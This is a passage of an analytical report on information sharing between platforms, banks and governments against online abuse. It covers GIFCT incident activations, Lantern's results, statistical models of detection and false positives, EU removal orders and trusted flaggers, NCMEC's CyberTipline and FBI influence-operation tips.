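Most attacks do not lead to an activation. In 2025, GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 incidents of offline violence, and GIFCT activated the framework for 14 of them, up from seven in 2024. (The current list in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* shows only five for 2024, omitting Mumbai and Aleppo, which GIFCT had included in its report for that year.) In 2026, GIFCT had activated the framework at least 24 times by October 21.

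A broader framework explains some of the increase, since six of the 14 activations in 2025 were Incident Advisories, a new type. But activations that opened the hash database also became more frequent, with four in 2024, two in 2025 and ten in 2026 by October 21. More attackers may be filming themselves, or the board may have become quicker to act.

One of the two activations in 2025 followed the killing of a ten-year-old Tajik boy, whom a 15-year-old stabbed at a school outside Moscow on December 16, as Meduza's *Murder of 10-year-old Tajik boy at school outside Moscow sparks international outcry* (2025) reported. The attacker live-streamed the stabbing. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) reports that staff were already discussing the violence with member companies when GIFCT activated the procedure at 8:32 a.m. US Eastern time, late afternoon in Moscow. They alerted every member, allowed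 companies to share hashes of the video and of still images from it, and notified the Russian government. Each company then searched its own service, where people had posted the footage in a range of contexts, and applied its own rules.

GIFCT ended the activation at 4:06 p.m. the next day, after about 31 and a half hours, based on the time since the attack and members' reports about attempts to upload new versions. By then members had added about 6,681 "visually distinct items" to the database. That phrase is probably misleading, because GIFCT's annual report gives almost the same number, 6,652, for the hashes with that label at the end of the year, so most of the "items" were probably altered copies of the same few recordings. GIFCT's summary omits when the attack took place and when the video first appeared, so outsiders can't use it to judge how fast the response was.

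According to GIFCT (2026), the activation after an attack in San Diego in May 2026 lasted almost two days but added only about 110 items. The number of items added depends more on how many people copy and edit the footage than on how long the activation lasts.

### Influence operations and private tips

Companies have no equivalent of Lantern for influence operations. No organization vets members, keeps a common vocabulary or requires a recipient to review a tip before using it. Instead, an investigator at one company contacts a counterpart at another, and no one counts each year how many tips they exchange or how many prove wrong. This is quick and flexible, but it depends on personal relationships, and outsiders learn of a tip only if a company chooses to mention it.

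Some of the organizations involved in these exchanges have closed, shrunk or withdrawn. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that had analyzed networks for Facebook and Twitter, lost most of its staff in 2024. In February 2025 US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had been a main source of government tips to platforms. X left GIFCT to focus on its internal safety work, although it had contributed regularly to Lantern in 2024.

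Companies still send each other tips directly, at least in some cases. One of Meta's 2025 investigations, for example, followed a tip from Google. Meta has also published web addresses and other traces of networks it removed, which any company can compare with its own records. But the only public evidence of direct contact is a few mentions in company reports, which aren't enough to tell whether investigators talk to one another as often as they did around the 2020 election.

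The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* lists several standing exchanges for scam signals. One is Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, through which Meta and partners in finance, retail and telecommunications have sent each other signals since 2024. Scams have identifiable victims and are illegal almost everywhere, but running a political page under a false name is often legal. A list of people who do so may also reveal their political opinions, which European law protects especially strictly. For these reasons, a company would find it harder to argue that sharing such a list was necessary and proportionate than to justify sharing scam signals.

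### How banks share

Banks have had formal arrangements for sharing information for more than twenty years, and they keep information about attacks largely separate from information about customers. They share information about attacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a nonprofit that the industry set up in 1999 after a presidential directive encouraged such centers. Its members exchange technical warnings, such as the addresses of phishing sites and hashes of malicious software, and mark them with a color code for how widely recipients may share them. These warnings resemble the content signals shared through Lantern, and few of them involve allegations against a customer.

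Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, allows financial institutions to tell one another about people and organizations they suspect of money laundering or terrorist activity. An institution must first notify the US Treasury and renew that notice every year. Before sharing, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has also given notice. The recipient must keep the information secure and may use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspected crime or deciding whether to keep an account open. Institutions that follow these conditions get a *safe harbor*, which protects them from liability for sharing.

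Suppose a bank notices that five new customers each receive several thousand dollars and send it within the hour to accounts at a second bank. If both banks have given notice, the first can name the customers and ask who owns the receiving accounts. The second might reply that all five payments went to one person, who opened the accounts with a single phone number. Neither bank could have established this from its own records, and neither has to worry that the customers will sue over the exchange. A social media company that sends a rival the phone number behind a suspicious network has no comparable protection under section 314(b), and has to rely on its privacy policy and its lawyers' reading of general privacy law. (Congress has legislated separately on cyber threat information.)

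The law also limits whom banks can share information with. At an event that Block (2026) described, a speaker said that financial institutions can share with police and with each other in specific situations, but have fewer ways to share signals beyond that. Sharing can also harm customers, because a bank can close an account partly because of another bank's suspicion, and the customer may never learn why.

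A law modeled on section 314(b) would suit Lantern fairly well, because the offense is clear, participants already go through vetting, and the main thing missing is legal certainty about sharing account details. It would suit influence operations much less well. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and the statute names the crimes they may discuss, whereas platforms often don't know who is behind an account and each defines inauthentic behavior differently. Legislators would first have to decide which kinds of political deception justify sending someone's personal details to a competitor.

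## Does sharing improve detection?

Lawmakers who wanted to protect information sharing between platforms would need to know how much abuse companies find only because a competitor warned them. Nobody has measured this well for social media, partly because the answer depends on what companies do with a warning.

### Three platforms and a million people

Suppose the same million people use three platforms, and 1,000 of them misuse their accounts on all three. Working alone, platform A detects 60% of these abusers, B 40% and C 20%. Each platform also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent people. Suppose also that the platforms' errors are independent, so whether A misses someone doesn't affect whether B detects them.

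An abuser escapes all three platforms with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 19.2%. If every platform acts on any platform's flag, they catch the other 80.8%. But the probability that no platform flags an innocent person is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, so they also act against about 3% of innocent people, or about 29,700. If the platforms instead wait until two of them have flagged the same person, they wrongly act against only about 300 people, but they catch only 34.4% of the abusers.

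| Rule | Abusers caught (of 1,000) | Innocent people flagged | Abusers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| B alone | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |
| C alone | 200 | 9,990 | 2.0% |
| Any one flag | 808 | about 29,700 | 2.7% |
| At least two flags | 344 | about 300 | 54% |

The weakest platform, C, gains the most from sharing. It would catch 808 abusers instead of 200 if it acted on every platform's flags, while A would catch 808 instead of 600. Under the two-flag rule, A would catch fewer abusers than it does alone unless it also kept acting on its own flags.

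A platform can also treat a rival's flag as a reason to investigate, as Lantern requires. If its reviewers never made a mistake, it would catch all 808 abusers and punish nobody else. But A would have to review about 19,900 more people than if it checked only its own flags, and it would find 208 more abusers, or one for roughly every 96 extra people reviewed.

### When platforms make the same mistakes

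The figure of 300 wrongly flagged people depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of each platform's false alarms have a common cause, such as software that all three bought and that mistakes fans posting in unison about a concert for a network of fake accounts. Then all three flag the same 999 innocent people, and the two-flag rule wrongly flags about 1,240 people instead of 300. If the platforms made all their mistakes about the same people, the rule would wrongly flag 9,990, as many as one platform does alone.

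The platforms may also detect the same abusers. If B noticed only abusers A had already noticed, and C only those B had noticed, acting on a flag from any platform would catch 600 abusers, and A would gain nothing from the other two.

Signals from different companies can match because they have a common cause. A company may act on a rival's warning without checking it and then pass the warning on, so a third company counts two flags where there was one judgment. Innocent people also behave alike because they react to the same news and are awake at the same hours. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) cites a study in which apparent coordination between different states' propaganda accounts lost its statistical support once the researchers included ordinary users for comparison.

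Iannucci and colleagues also calculated how much independent evidence helps detection. They score each pair of accounts by how closely in time the two act on the same link, hashtag or post, compared with what chance would produce. With M equally strong, independent kinds of evidence, the signal needed to detect a coordinated group falls to 1/√M of what one kind would require, so four kinds would halve it. Two kinds that always occur together, such as a hashtag and a link in one prewritten post, would add much less. Their result concerns kinds of behavior, but the same reasoning applies to companies. A second company's opinion helps to the extent that it rests on evidence the first company did not have.

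### Lantern's results and the missing comparison

Applying the model to a real program requires knowing what each company catches alone, which Lantern's published results omit. They include the accounts, web addresses and pieces of content that companies acted on after receiving a signal, but not any action the sending company had already taken.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting results | not given | 10 | 26 |
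| Accounts acted on | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted on | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

(The figures for 2023 are what remains after subtracting the two later years from the program's three-year totals.)

The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, a summary page, swaps two of Lantern's 2025 figures, listing 27,646 pieces of content and 17,778 web addresses. The full Lantern report lists 17,778 pieces of content and 27,646 web addresses. The full report is correct on this point, because its three-year total for content is 26,119, less than the summary page gives for 2025 alone. The full report also gives the number of accounts as 31,485 in one place and 31,504 in another.

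Between 2024 and 2025, the number of shared signals more than tripled, to nearly a million, while the number of accounts acted on fell by 69%. More companies reported results in 2025, so missing reports alone can't explain the fall. The most likely explanation is that companies shared far fewer account details, which are the most direct way to find an account.

The 2024 figure may also have been unusually high. Lantern grew from 12 companies to 26 that year, and new members could search a backlog of several hundred thousand older signals. The Tech Coalition describes one new member that compared past signals with recent high-risk conversations on its service and found several users discussing the abuse of their own children. A company can work through such a backlog only once. If so, 2025 was a return to the 2023 level, although a program with more than twice as many members should probably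 have done better.

Other explanations are harder to check. Some signals become outdated. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that offenders change their methods, and it wants companies to share more recent events because recipients have often dealt with older activity by the time they look it up. Definitions also changed. The 2024 count of web addresses included 123,044 that companies had blocked users from sharing, while the 2025 report has only one combined category. One large company could also have produced most of the 2024 total, but outsiders can't tell because the Tech Coalition publishes no figures by company.

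None of these figures measures what sharing added. They leave out the sender's own actions but may include accounts that the recipient would have found by itself. In one sextortion case from 2025, Meta's signals led Roblox and Discord to new accounts but also matched accounts that both companies had already removed. The report for 2024 therefore goes too far in describing the results as outcomes that "would not have been possible without cross-industry collaboration".

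The Tech Coalition calls its totals the minimum confirmed impact because some companies do not report everything. The totals may undercount the actions that followed a signal, but they are closer to an upper limit on the actions a signal caused, since some might have happened anyway. The same caution applies to the figure of more than 350,000 enforcement actions since 2023 in the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026).

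Suppose that a company receives 1,000 signals and removes 300 accounts, 240 of which its own systems would have found within a month. Sharing then led to 60 additional removals and 240 earlier ones. Earlier removal matters because a month is a long time for a child facing extortion. But the total of 300 doesn't show how many of the accounts would have been found without sharing.

Companies could measure how much sharing improves detection without leaving abusers alone as an experiment. Most of them review shared signals by hand and can't look at everything on the first day. If they reviewed urgent cases first and the rest in random order, they could check how many accounts near the end of the queue their own systems had already caught. The Tech Coalition has planned a simpler step for 2026, in which companies record when a signal matches an account they had already acted on independently.

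### INHOPE's 1.4 days and 41 days

INHOPE is a network of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that receive reports of child abuse images. The hotlines exchange these reports through a shared system and notify the police and hosting companies. According to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*, having a local member reduces removal times from "up to 41 days" to "as little as 1.4 days". INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) presents the same comparison as the best argument for expanding the network.

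The two figures are extremes, so their ratio is a poor guide to a typical case. The annual report also breaks down removal times. Hosts removed 10% of web addresses within a day, 21% in two to seven days and 69% after more than a week. Even if every address in the last group had come down after exactly seven days, and all the others at once, the average would be 4.8 days. The 1.4-day figure must therefore describe a faster subset, or the breakdown is wrong. INHOPE warns that staff enter these times by hand as a low priority, and that the real times may be shorter.

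Countries with and without a hotline probably differ in other ways. A country that can support a hotline is more likely to have clear laws against the material, police who respond to reports and hosting companies with staff to handle complaints. People who run abuse sites have reason to choose hosts that ignore complaints. Some of the 41 days may reflect that choice of host, in which case opening a hotline in the same country would not change that part. Countries also define a child and illegal material differently.

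A fairer test would follow one country before and after its hotline opened, and compare it with a similar country that had none. Zambia and Andorra joined the INHOPE network in 2025, but they may provide little data because neither is among the main hosting countries. The network already covers the largest host, the Netherlands, which now has two hotlines. INHOPE traced 43% of suspected records there.

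Fast removal also helps less if the material comes back. According to INHOPE, site operators increasingly keep copies and relaunch with a new host in a new jurisdiction right after a takedown. Forum operators are especially good at this, and forums made up 62% of reports in 2025. A hotline quite likely speeds up removal, since somebody has to notify the host in its own language and under its own law, but INHOPE's numbers don't show by how much.

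### What older studies of sharing found

Better comparisons come from the fight against phishing, spam and malicious software. They are older, and none is a randomized experiment.

The most direct study of whether sharing improves detection dates from 2008. Banks were hiring specialist companies to take down websites that imitated them. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton received lists of fake sites from two such companies, which did not share with each other, so they could see which sites the company hired by a bank had missed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a blog post on the research, reports that a fake site lasted about five days longer if the hired company never learned of it, and about two days longer if it learned late. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* adds that the hired company was unaware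 of more than a third of the pages. Once it knew about a page, it could usually remove it within 24 hours.

This comparison comes close to measuring what happens without sharing, because the right company knew about some sites and not others. The two groups may still have differed in other ways, for example if fewer people visited the sites that a company missed. Moore and Clayton estimated, using what they called a rough model, that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

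In a comment on the post, a vice president of Cyveillance, a security company, objected that finding fake sites takes expensive technology and staff. He argued that if the best companies had to give their data to weaker rivals, they would quit the business and leave the banks with the worst. Platform A in the three-platform model is in this position, since it supplies most of the detections and gains the least. Moore and Clayton pointed to antivirus companies, which had shared samples of suspect software since the early 1990s without leaving the market. They also noted that the banks, as the paying customers, could insist on sharing.

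Google ran a larger test across its own services. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016), Thomas, Amira and colleagues collected 45 million internet addresses used to abuse any of six Google services over two weeks in April 2015. The abuse included spam email, fake accounts, fake YouTube likes and malicious websites. The researchers then measured how much of the abuse on one service came from addresses that another service had reported within the same day.

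On average, a service could have blocked 14% of its abusive traffic this way, but the maximum was 13% for Gmail spam and 43% for the mass creation of fake accounts. Only 6% of the addresses attacked two or more services in a day, but they accounted for between 5% and 43% of the abuse, depending on the service. A small overlap between lists can therefore still be useful if it includes the addresses responsible for the most abuse.

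As in the model, sharing risked blocking honest users. Many households or customers can use one internet address, and 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic. Blocking the addresses that just one other service had reported would have turned away as many as 16% of the honest people trying to open an account, depending on whose list it was. Thomas and colleagues call this an upper bound because some of those people may have been undetected abusers. Requiring stronger evidence was of limited help because it also reduced detection. The 43% figure for fake accounts came from addresses that often failed the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, and it dropped to 10% when the researchers counted only addresses that failed more than 90% of the time.

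The addresses also went out of date quickly. Two-thirds were abusive on only one of the fourteen days, partly because internet providers reassign them to other customers. Within days, a platform using the list would be blocking people who had nothing to do with the abuse. Email addresses and usernames last longer, but they also go out of date, which is why the Tech Coalition worries about stale signals.

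The six services all belonged to Google, so they could share addresses without legal obstacles or conflicting definitions of abuse. Competing companies would probably have gained less from the same addresses. But the six services faced very different kinds of abuse, and two social networks fighting the same extortion ring might have more offenders in common than Gmail and YouTube do.

Sharing with someone who can remove the abuse has a clearer effect, though perhaps a brief one. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, followed more than 28,000 web addresses hosting malware that the nonprofit StopBadware had reported to 41 organizations between 2010 and 2015. Reported sites were cleaned up sooner and were less likely to be infected again. But the companies' general performance did not reliably improve after one exchange, as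 some became faster and others slower.

### How much do companies' lists overlap?

Companies can learn more from each other when they know different things, and in the security industry they mostly do. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading sellers of threat intelligence, meaning lists of addresses, domains and files that attackers use. For 22 groups of attackers that both sellers claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4% of the entries appeared in both lists, and the second seller had those entries about a month after the first.

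A small overlap between sellers' threat lists can be read as a strong argument for sharing. Suppose two sellers each list 1,000 items and have 30 in common. The second seller has found 3% of the first's items, so if they search independently, it has presumably found about 3% of all items. The total would then be about 33,000, and the two lists together would cover about 6% of it. But the sellers have different customers and probably see different attacks, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. Some entries may also be wrong, and nobody has a complete list to check them against.

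Errors are common in at least some shared data. Jin, Kim and colleagues, in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, examined about six million records shared by ten public sources from 2014 to 2023. About 72% of the web addresses were shared no later than they appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used service that checks files and links. Descriptions of malicious software arrived much later, and 19% of the records about attackers contained incorrect information. If the same were true of platforms, they could share web addresses fairly safely but would need to check claims about who is behind a network.

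Lantern has no figure for how much of the information it shares is already known, but another sharing program does. More than 4,000 volunteers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition during the pandemic to list malicious websites. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat et al., 2022) found that existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the sites when the coalition listed them. For sites that exploited the pandemic, the coalition's specialty, the figure was only 25.1%, so most of those listings were new to the existing systems.

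However, those sites were at most 3.6% of the list. The coalition accepted a site only after VirusTotal had confirmed it, which kept false alarms low but filtered out many of the members' own discoveries. A platform that acted only on reports it could already confirm would likewise protect innocent users but discard some of the warnings that make sharing worthwhile.

### Influence operations

Research on disguised political networks has tested a slightly different question, whether a pattern learned on one platform helps find the same people on another. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, trained models on Twitter's archives of four state-linked operations, using only the times of an account's actions and whether each was a post, a reply or a repost. They then applied the models to Reddit accounts of the Internet Research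 Agency, the Russian troll farm, without giving them any examples from Reddit.

The study measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen troll account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The timing models scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on Reddit. Models based on what the accounts wrote scored up to 0.98 within one platform, but only 0.81 when moved from Twitter to Reddit. The trolls wrote differently for each audience but apparently worked the same hours, and the time of day explains most of the result.

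The method's main weakness is that a second operation kept the same office hours, as do ordinary institutions, so the pattern can suggest that someone runs an account as part of a job, but not who employs them. The test was also small and fairly balanced, with 96 troll accounts and about 160 ordinary ones, whereas on a real platform ordinary accounts vastly outnumber trolls. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 would mean catching about 37% of trolls while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary accounts. With 1,000 trolls among a million accounts, the method would flag about 370 trolls and nearly 10,000 ordinary accounts. The accounts tested also date from 2015 to 2018, and an operator who schedules posts by software could choose different hours.

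Still, the method could suit rivals wary of exchanging personal data, because a company could pass on the pattern without naming anyone. The recipient would search its own accounts and investigate the highest-ranked ones.

Other networks become visible only when someone looks at many accounts together. Tian and Rizoiu found that Telegram channels that forwarded the same sources also published original posts in the same ten-minute windows more often than chance would predict, although each channel looked normal by itself. According to a formula from Iannucci and colleagues, no test can reliably detect a small group of k coordinating accounts among n if the average score of a coordinating pair is less than about √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) standard deviations above chance. This threshold rises as k falls, so a company that sees only part of the group generally needs a stronger signal to detect it.

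Suppose an operator has 100 accounts, 20 on each of five platforms, and 10,000 accounts on each platform are discussing the same subject. A platform working alone needs a signal of at least 0.81. If the five pooled their records, they would be looking for 100 accounts among 50,000, and the minimum would fall to 0.35. This optimistically assumes that accounts on different platforms resemble each other as closely as accounts on the same one. Pooling would also require companies to exchange detailed activity records for 50,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

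Studies without a list of confirmed culprits can't show whether such pooling works in practice. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* connected accounts on X, Telegram and Facebook that shared unusually similar sets of web addresses in May and June 2024. To reduce false alarms, it excluded people who had shared fewer than ten addresses and ignored the most popular ones. But no platform confirmed which accounts were fake, so the connections are leads for investigators, and their error rate is unknown. Iannucci and colleagues tested search methods on 26 known operations, and their results are a reason to be careful with such leads. The methods nearly always found a group of accounts that acted together more than chance would explain, even when that group was not the operation.

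### Extremists who move to lenient platforms

Detection by one company may also push abusers toward another. For her book *Safe Havens for Hate*, Tamar Mitts of Columbia University studied the online behavior of more than 100 hate groups and militant organizations, from the Proud Boys to Islamic State. According to the summary of her findings in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025), the groups deliberately spread across platforms, looking for the largest audience they can reach without having to change their message. Twitter users who moved to the laxer network Gab after being suspended were significantly more likely to post hateful content and to engage with posts from the Oath Keepers, an American militia.

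This is a good reason not to judge enforcement from one company's data alone. It doesn't show that suspension backfires overall, because people who follow a movement to Gab are likely to be its most committed supporters. Others may have given up, and those who moved probably reached fewer people than they had on Twitter.

If all platforms adopted similar rules, abusers would have no lenient platform to move to. Mitts calls the adoption of similar rules convergence and warns that it can "give too much power over online speech to a small number of actors." Judging by the model, companies that adopt the same definitions, and perhaps the same software, will also tend to make the same mistakes. When one platform wrongly removes a user, the others will then agree, and their agreement will make the removal look correct.

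Stabile, a researcher of political violence, accepts much of this but thinks that Mitts understates the value of cooperation in emergencies because she concentrates on text. When an attacker streams a murder, GIFCT's emergency procedures help the companies stop copies of a particular video. Stabile considers these procedures a marked improvement on the late 2010s. The reasoning is sound, because a recording of a killing needs much less interpretation than a political post, which leaves the companies less to agree on. But Stabile relies on judgment about how the procedures work and does not measure how much faster the videos disappear.

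Stabile also describes an exception to the pattern of migration. In late 2022, members of the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network, began moving from Telegram to the messaging app TamTam to avoid removals. TamTam removed more than a dozen of their channels although it did not belong to GIFCT, so cooperation through a consortium is evidently not the only way to stop migration. Stabile suggests that close monitoring and public pressure may limit such moves, and that researchers should study the case.

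### What the evidence supports for each kind of abuse

The case for sharing is strongest for known files, because it makes little sense for every company to find the same abuse video separately. But it is unclear whether companies use what they receive. In 2025 they shared 369,230 hashes through Lantern but reported acting on only 17,778 pieces of content. Many of the hashed files may not have appeared on other services. But most members look up signals by hand, and nobody can manually compare hundreds of thousands of hashes with a platform's uploads.

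Sharing probably helps platforms detect repeat offenders when a signal is recent and identifies a particular account on the recipient's service. The phishing study shows the harm a missed warning can do, and Lantern's username trial shows how useful a precise warning can be, although the trial didn't record how many of the accounts the recipient would have found anyway. Large lists of loosely related details are much less promising, since Google's experience suggests that they go out of date quickly and catch many innocent people.

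Sharing plausibly helps during live attacks, when companies have only hours to respond and can use a hash or a description of the attacker immediately, but nobody has properly measured the benefit. To measure it, researchers would need GIFCT to publish when each copy of a video appeared and when each company removed it, and they would need the same times for companies outside GIFCT.

The evidence that sharing improves detection is weakest for disguised networks. A tip can start an investigation that would never have begun otherwise, as happened with the Russian operation on more than 30 platforms, and timing patterns carry over from one platform to another. But detecting the networks that are hardest for one company to see would also require companies to pool the most information about innocent users. No published study has compared what companies found with such tips to what they would have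 found without them.

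## How do government referral programs work?

Some platform investigations start with tips from governments, which can learn things that no company can see in its own records. Officials, approved organizations and platforms report abuse to one another through four channels. People often confuse them because each begins with a report about a post or account and may end with its removal. The channels differ in who makes the decision and in what the affected person can do about the decision.

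If German police find a bomb-making video on a site based in another EU country, they can send the site a referral, which leaves the decision to the site, or a removal order, which gives it one hour to take the video down. A private organization that a regulator has approved can also report the video through a priority channel. The site must review that report before ordinary complaints but still makes its own decision.

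In the fourth channel, platforms report to the authorities. US law requires an American site that finds a child abuse video to report it to NCMEC, the nonprofit that also keeps the main American hash list.

| Channel | Who starts it | May the platform refuse? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Police or another government body | Yes | The user, to the platform |
| Removal order | An authority with legal power to issue it | No, though it can go to court | The platform and the user, in court |
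| Priority channel | An approved organization | Yes, after a prompt review | The user or the organization, to the platform |
| Mandatory report | The platform | No, once it knows of a suspected offense | Nobody can appeal the report itself |

A removal order places the strictest obligation on the platform, but it also gives users the clearest right of appeal. Researchers at VUB, a university in Brussels, explain that both the hosting company and the person who posted the material can challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it. A referral leaves no official decision for a court to review. If the site deletes the material, it does so under its own rules, and the user may never learn that the police were involved.

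### Referrals and removal orders in Europe

Britain set up the first police unit of this kind, the Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit, in 2010. Its officers look for terrorist material and ask platforms to remove it. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Together, We're Tackling Online Terrorism* credits the unit with the removal of 310,000 items, though that figure is several years old.

The latest official figure, from Counter Terrorism Policing, is more than 11,000 referrals in 2024. It counts reports the unit received, many of them from the public, and doesn't show how many requests the unit sent to platforms or how many the platforms refused. Companies' own reports are unlikely to include these numbers. *Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit*, a page by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, notes that companies treat removals requested by the unit as enforcement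 of their terms of service.

Europol, the EU's police agency, has a similar Internet Referral Unit. It also organizes action days, when investigators from several countries send platforms the links they have collected over the preceding weeks. Red Sky Alliance reports that an operation focused on gaming services on November 13, 2025 produced 5,408 links to jihadist material, 1,070 to violent right-wing propaganda and 105 to racist or xenophobic content. World Border Security Congress' *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda* reports that investigators from 13 countries referred 17,298 links on 40 platforms in the largest action day so far. These totals count every link police sent, whether or not the platform removed it.

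Removal orders are much rarer than referrals. The EU's regulation on terrorist content has allowed national authorities to issue them since 2022, but the European Commission knew of only about 349, from six member states, by the end of 2023. Germany's federal police issued 482 in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Irish police issued one in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

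*Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, attributes the decline in Germany to companies removing more material after a referral, which made an order unnecessary. The decline therefore doesn't mean that police found less. Complying with those referrals was legally voluntary, but a company that receives one from the German police knows that a binding order may follow, so it isn't entirely free to refuse.

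### Trusted flaggers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to notices from *trusted flaggers*, organizations that a national regulator has approved to report a particular kind of illegal content. Trusted flaggers can be charities, industry bodies or public authorities. *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers under the EU Digital Services* (2026) lists the conditions for approval, which include expertise, independence from platforms and accurate, objective reporting. A regulator can suspend or revoke a flagger's status if it sends imprecise or poorly supported notices. Each flagger must publish an annual report.

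Germany had one trusted flagger in 2024 and four in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. The new ones included HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, and the national federation of consumer organizations.

Giving a notice priority does not guarantee removal. heise online's *Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the consumer federation filed a complaint about Google's handling of its notices. A children's toy that is illegal to sell in the EU stayed online after one such notice. The European Commission has been preparing guidelines on how regulators should appoint flaggers and how platforms should treat those that misuse their status.

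### What a high compliance rate means

Hosting companies failed to carry out 0.8% of Germany's 245 removal orders in 2025, or about two orders, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). In France, the trusted flagger Point de Contact received 122,317 reports that year and classified 45,086 items as illegal. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) gives an overall removal rate of 97%.

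Rates like these show that the notices reach the right people and that companies rarely resist, but not that the notices were correct. Suppose police refer 1,000 links, and 50 of them lead to news reports or research archives that the site's rules allow. A site that checks every link properly will remove 950, a compliance rate of 95%, while one that deletes everything without looking will reach 100%. Only an independent review of a sample of the removed material could show which site did better.

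The removal rate also depends on what the authorities send. Point de Contact's removal rate for intimate images posted without consent was only 64%, probably in part because a moderator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to have it posted.

Platforms can also comply with an order without deleting the material. According to X's *TERREG Report 2025*, X withholds material in the EU within an hour of a valid order, but people elsewhere may still be able to see it. X did this for three accounts and 12 posts in 2025, so the orders are a very small part of moderation on at least one large platform.

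### The CyberTipline

NCMEC has run the CyberTipline since 1998. American companies must report child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of them, but the law doesn't require companies to search for them. A company typically finds a file by matching its hash, then sends NCMEC the file and whatever it chooses to include about the user. NCMEC's staff try to work out where the offense took place and make the report available to police there.

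NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. About 77% concerned users outside the United States.

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on, usually user details, images and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it lacks such details or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. In 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together, these are about two million more than the number of reports it received, perhaps because some reports went to more than one country.

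More than 10% of companies' reports didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offense occurred. Twelve companies that each sent at least 100 reports, including Zoom, Grindr and xAI, left out this information in more than half of them. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in AI training data, with no usable information about an offender or victim. Those reports made up about 5% of all company reports, so Amazon may account for up to half of the reports that were too incomplete to locate the offense. NCMEC says that Amazon, Grindr and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

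The law helps explain the poor reports. It penalizes companies that knowingly fail to report, but lets them decide most of what a report contains. A cautious company therefore has good reason to report anything doubtful and less reason to spend time making the report useful.

The main outside scrutiny in 2026 came from Charles Grassley, Republican chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, who wrote to technology companies that spring about inadequate reports. The Washington Times (2026) noted that eight companies sent 81% of all reports, and that false positives waste investigators' time. Grassley's letters rely on NCMEC's findings, so they are not an independent measurement. NCMEC is well placed to judge whether a report includes a location, but its annual report doesn't give the share of reports that led police to an offender or a child, which would be a much better test of quality.

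The number of reports also depends on whether companies are allowed to search for abuse. A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules let messaging services search voluntarily, but it expired on April 3, 2026. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) says reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% during an earlier gap in the law.

### The FBI's tips about foreign networks

The FBI created its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) explains how its tips worked. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign government controlled certain accounts. Officials would edit the intelligence to protect its sources, and the FBI would send the unclassified remainder to the company. The tips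 usually included usernames, email addresses, internet addresses or websites.

The company then investigated and decided whether the accounts broke its rules. If it found more, it could tell the FBI that a court order would produce useful records, and those records sometimes led to new tips. The FBI had previously offered classified information, which was of little use because few company employees had security clearances.

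In the three months before the November 2020 election, the FBI held 29 meetings with 13 companies, always one company at a time. The companies sometimes refused to act on the information they received. One told the FBI that it had taken no action, and another removed some accounts but kept others that it judged to be within its rules.

FBI officials said they shared information about foreign actors, not about the content of posts, and gave companies no instructions. But the FBI sometimes did share information about content. On October 13, 2020, it sent ten documents to six companies. Seven of them covered Iranian operatives, including hashtags the FBI expected the operatives to use. A hashtag is a riskier signal than a username, because ordinary Americans may be using it too. The FBI had no specific policy for these exchanges until February 2024, when it adopted a classified one.

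### Election officials and the Election Integrity Partnership

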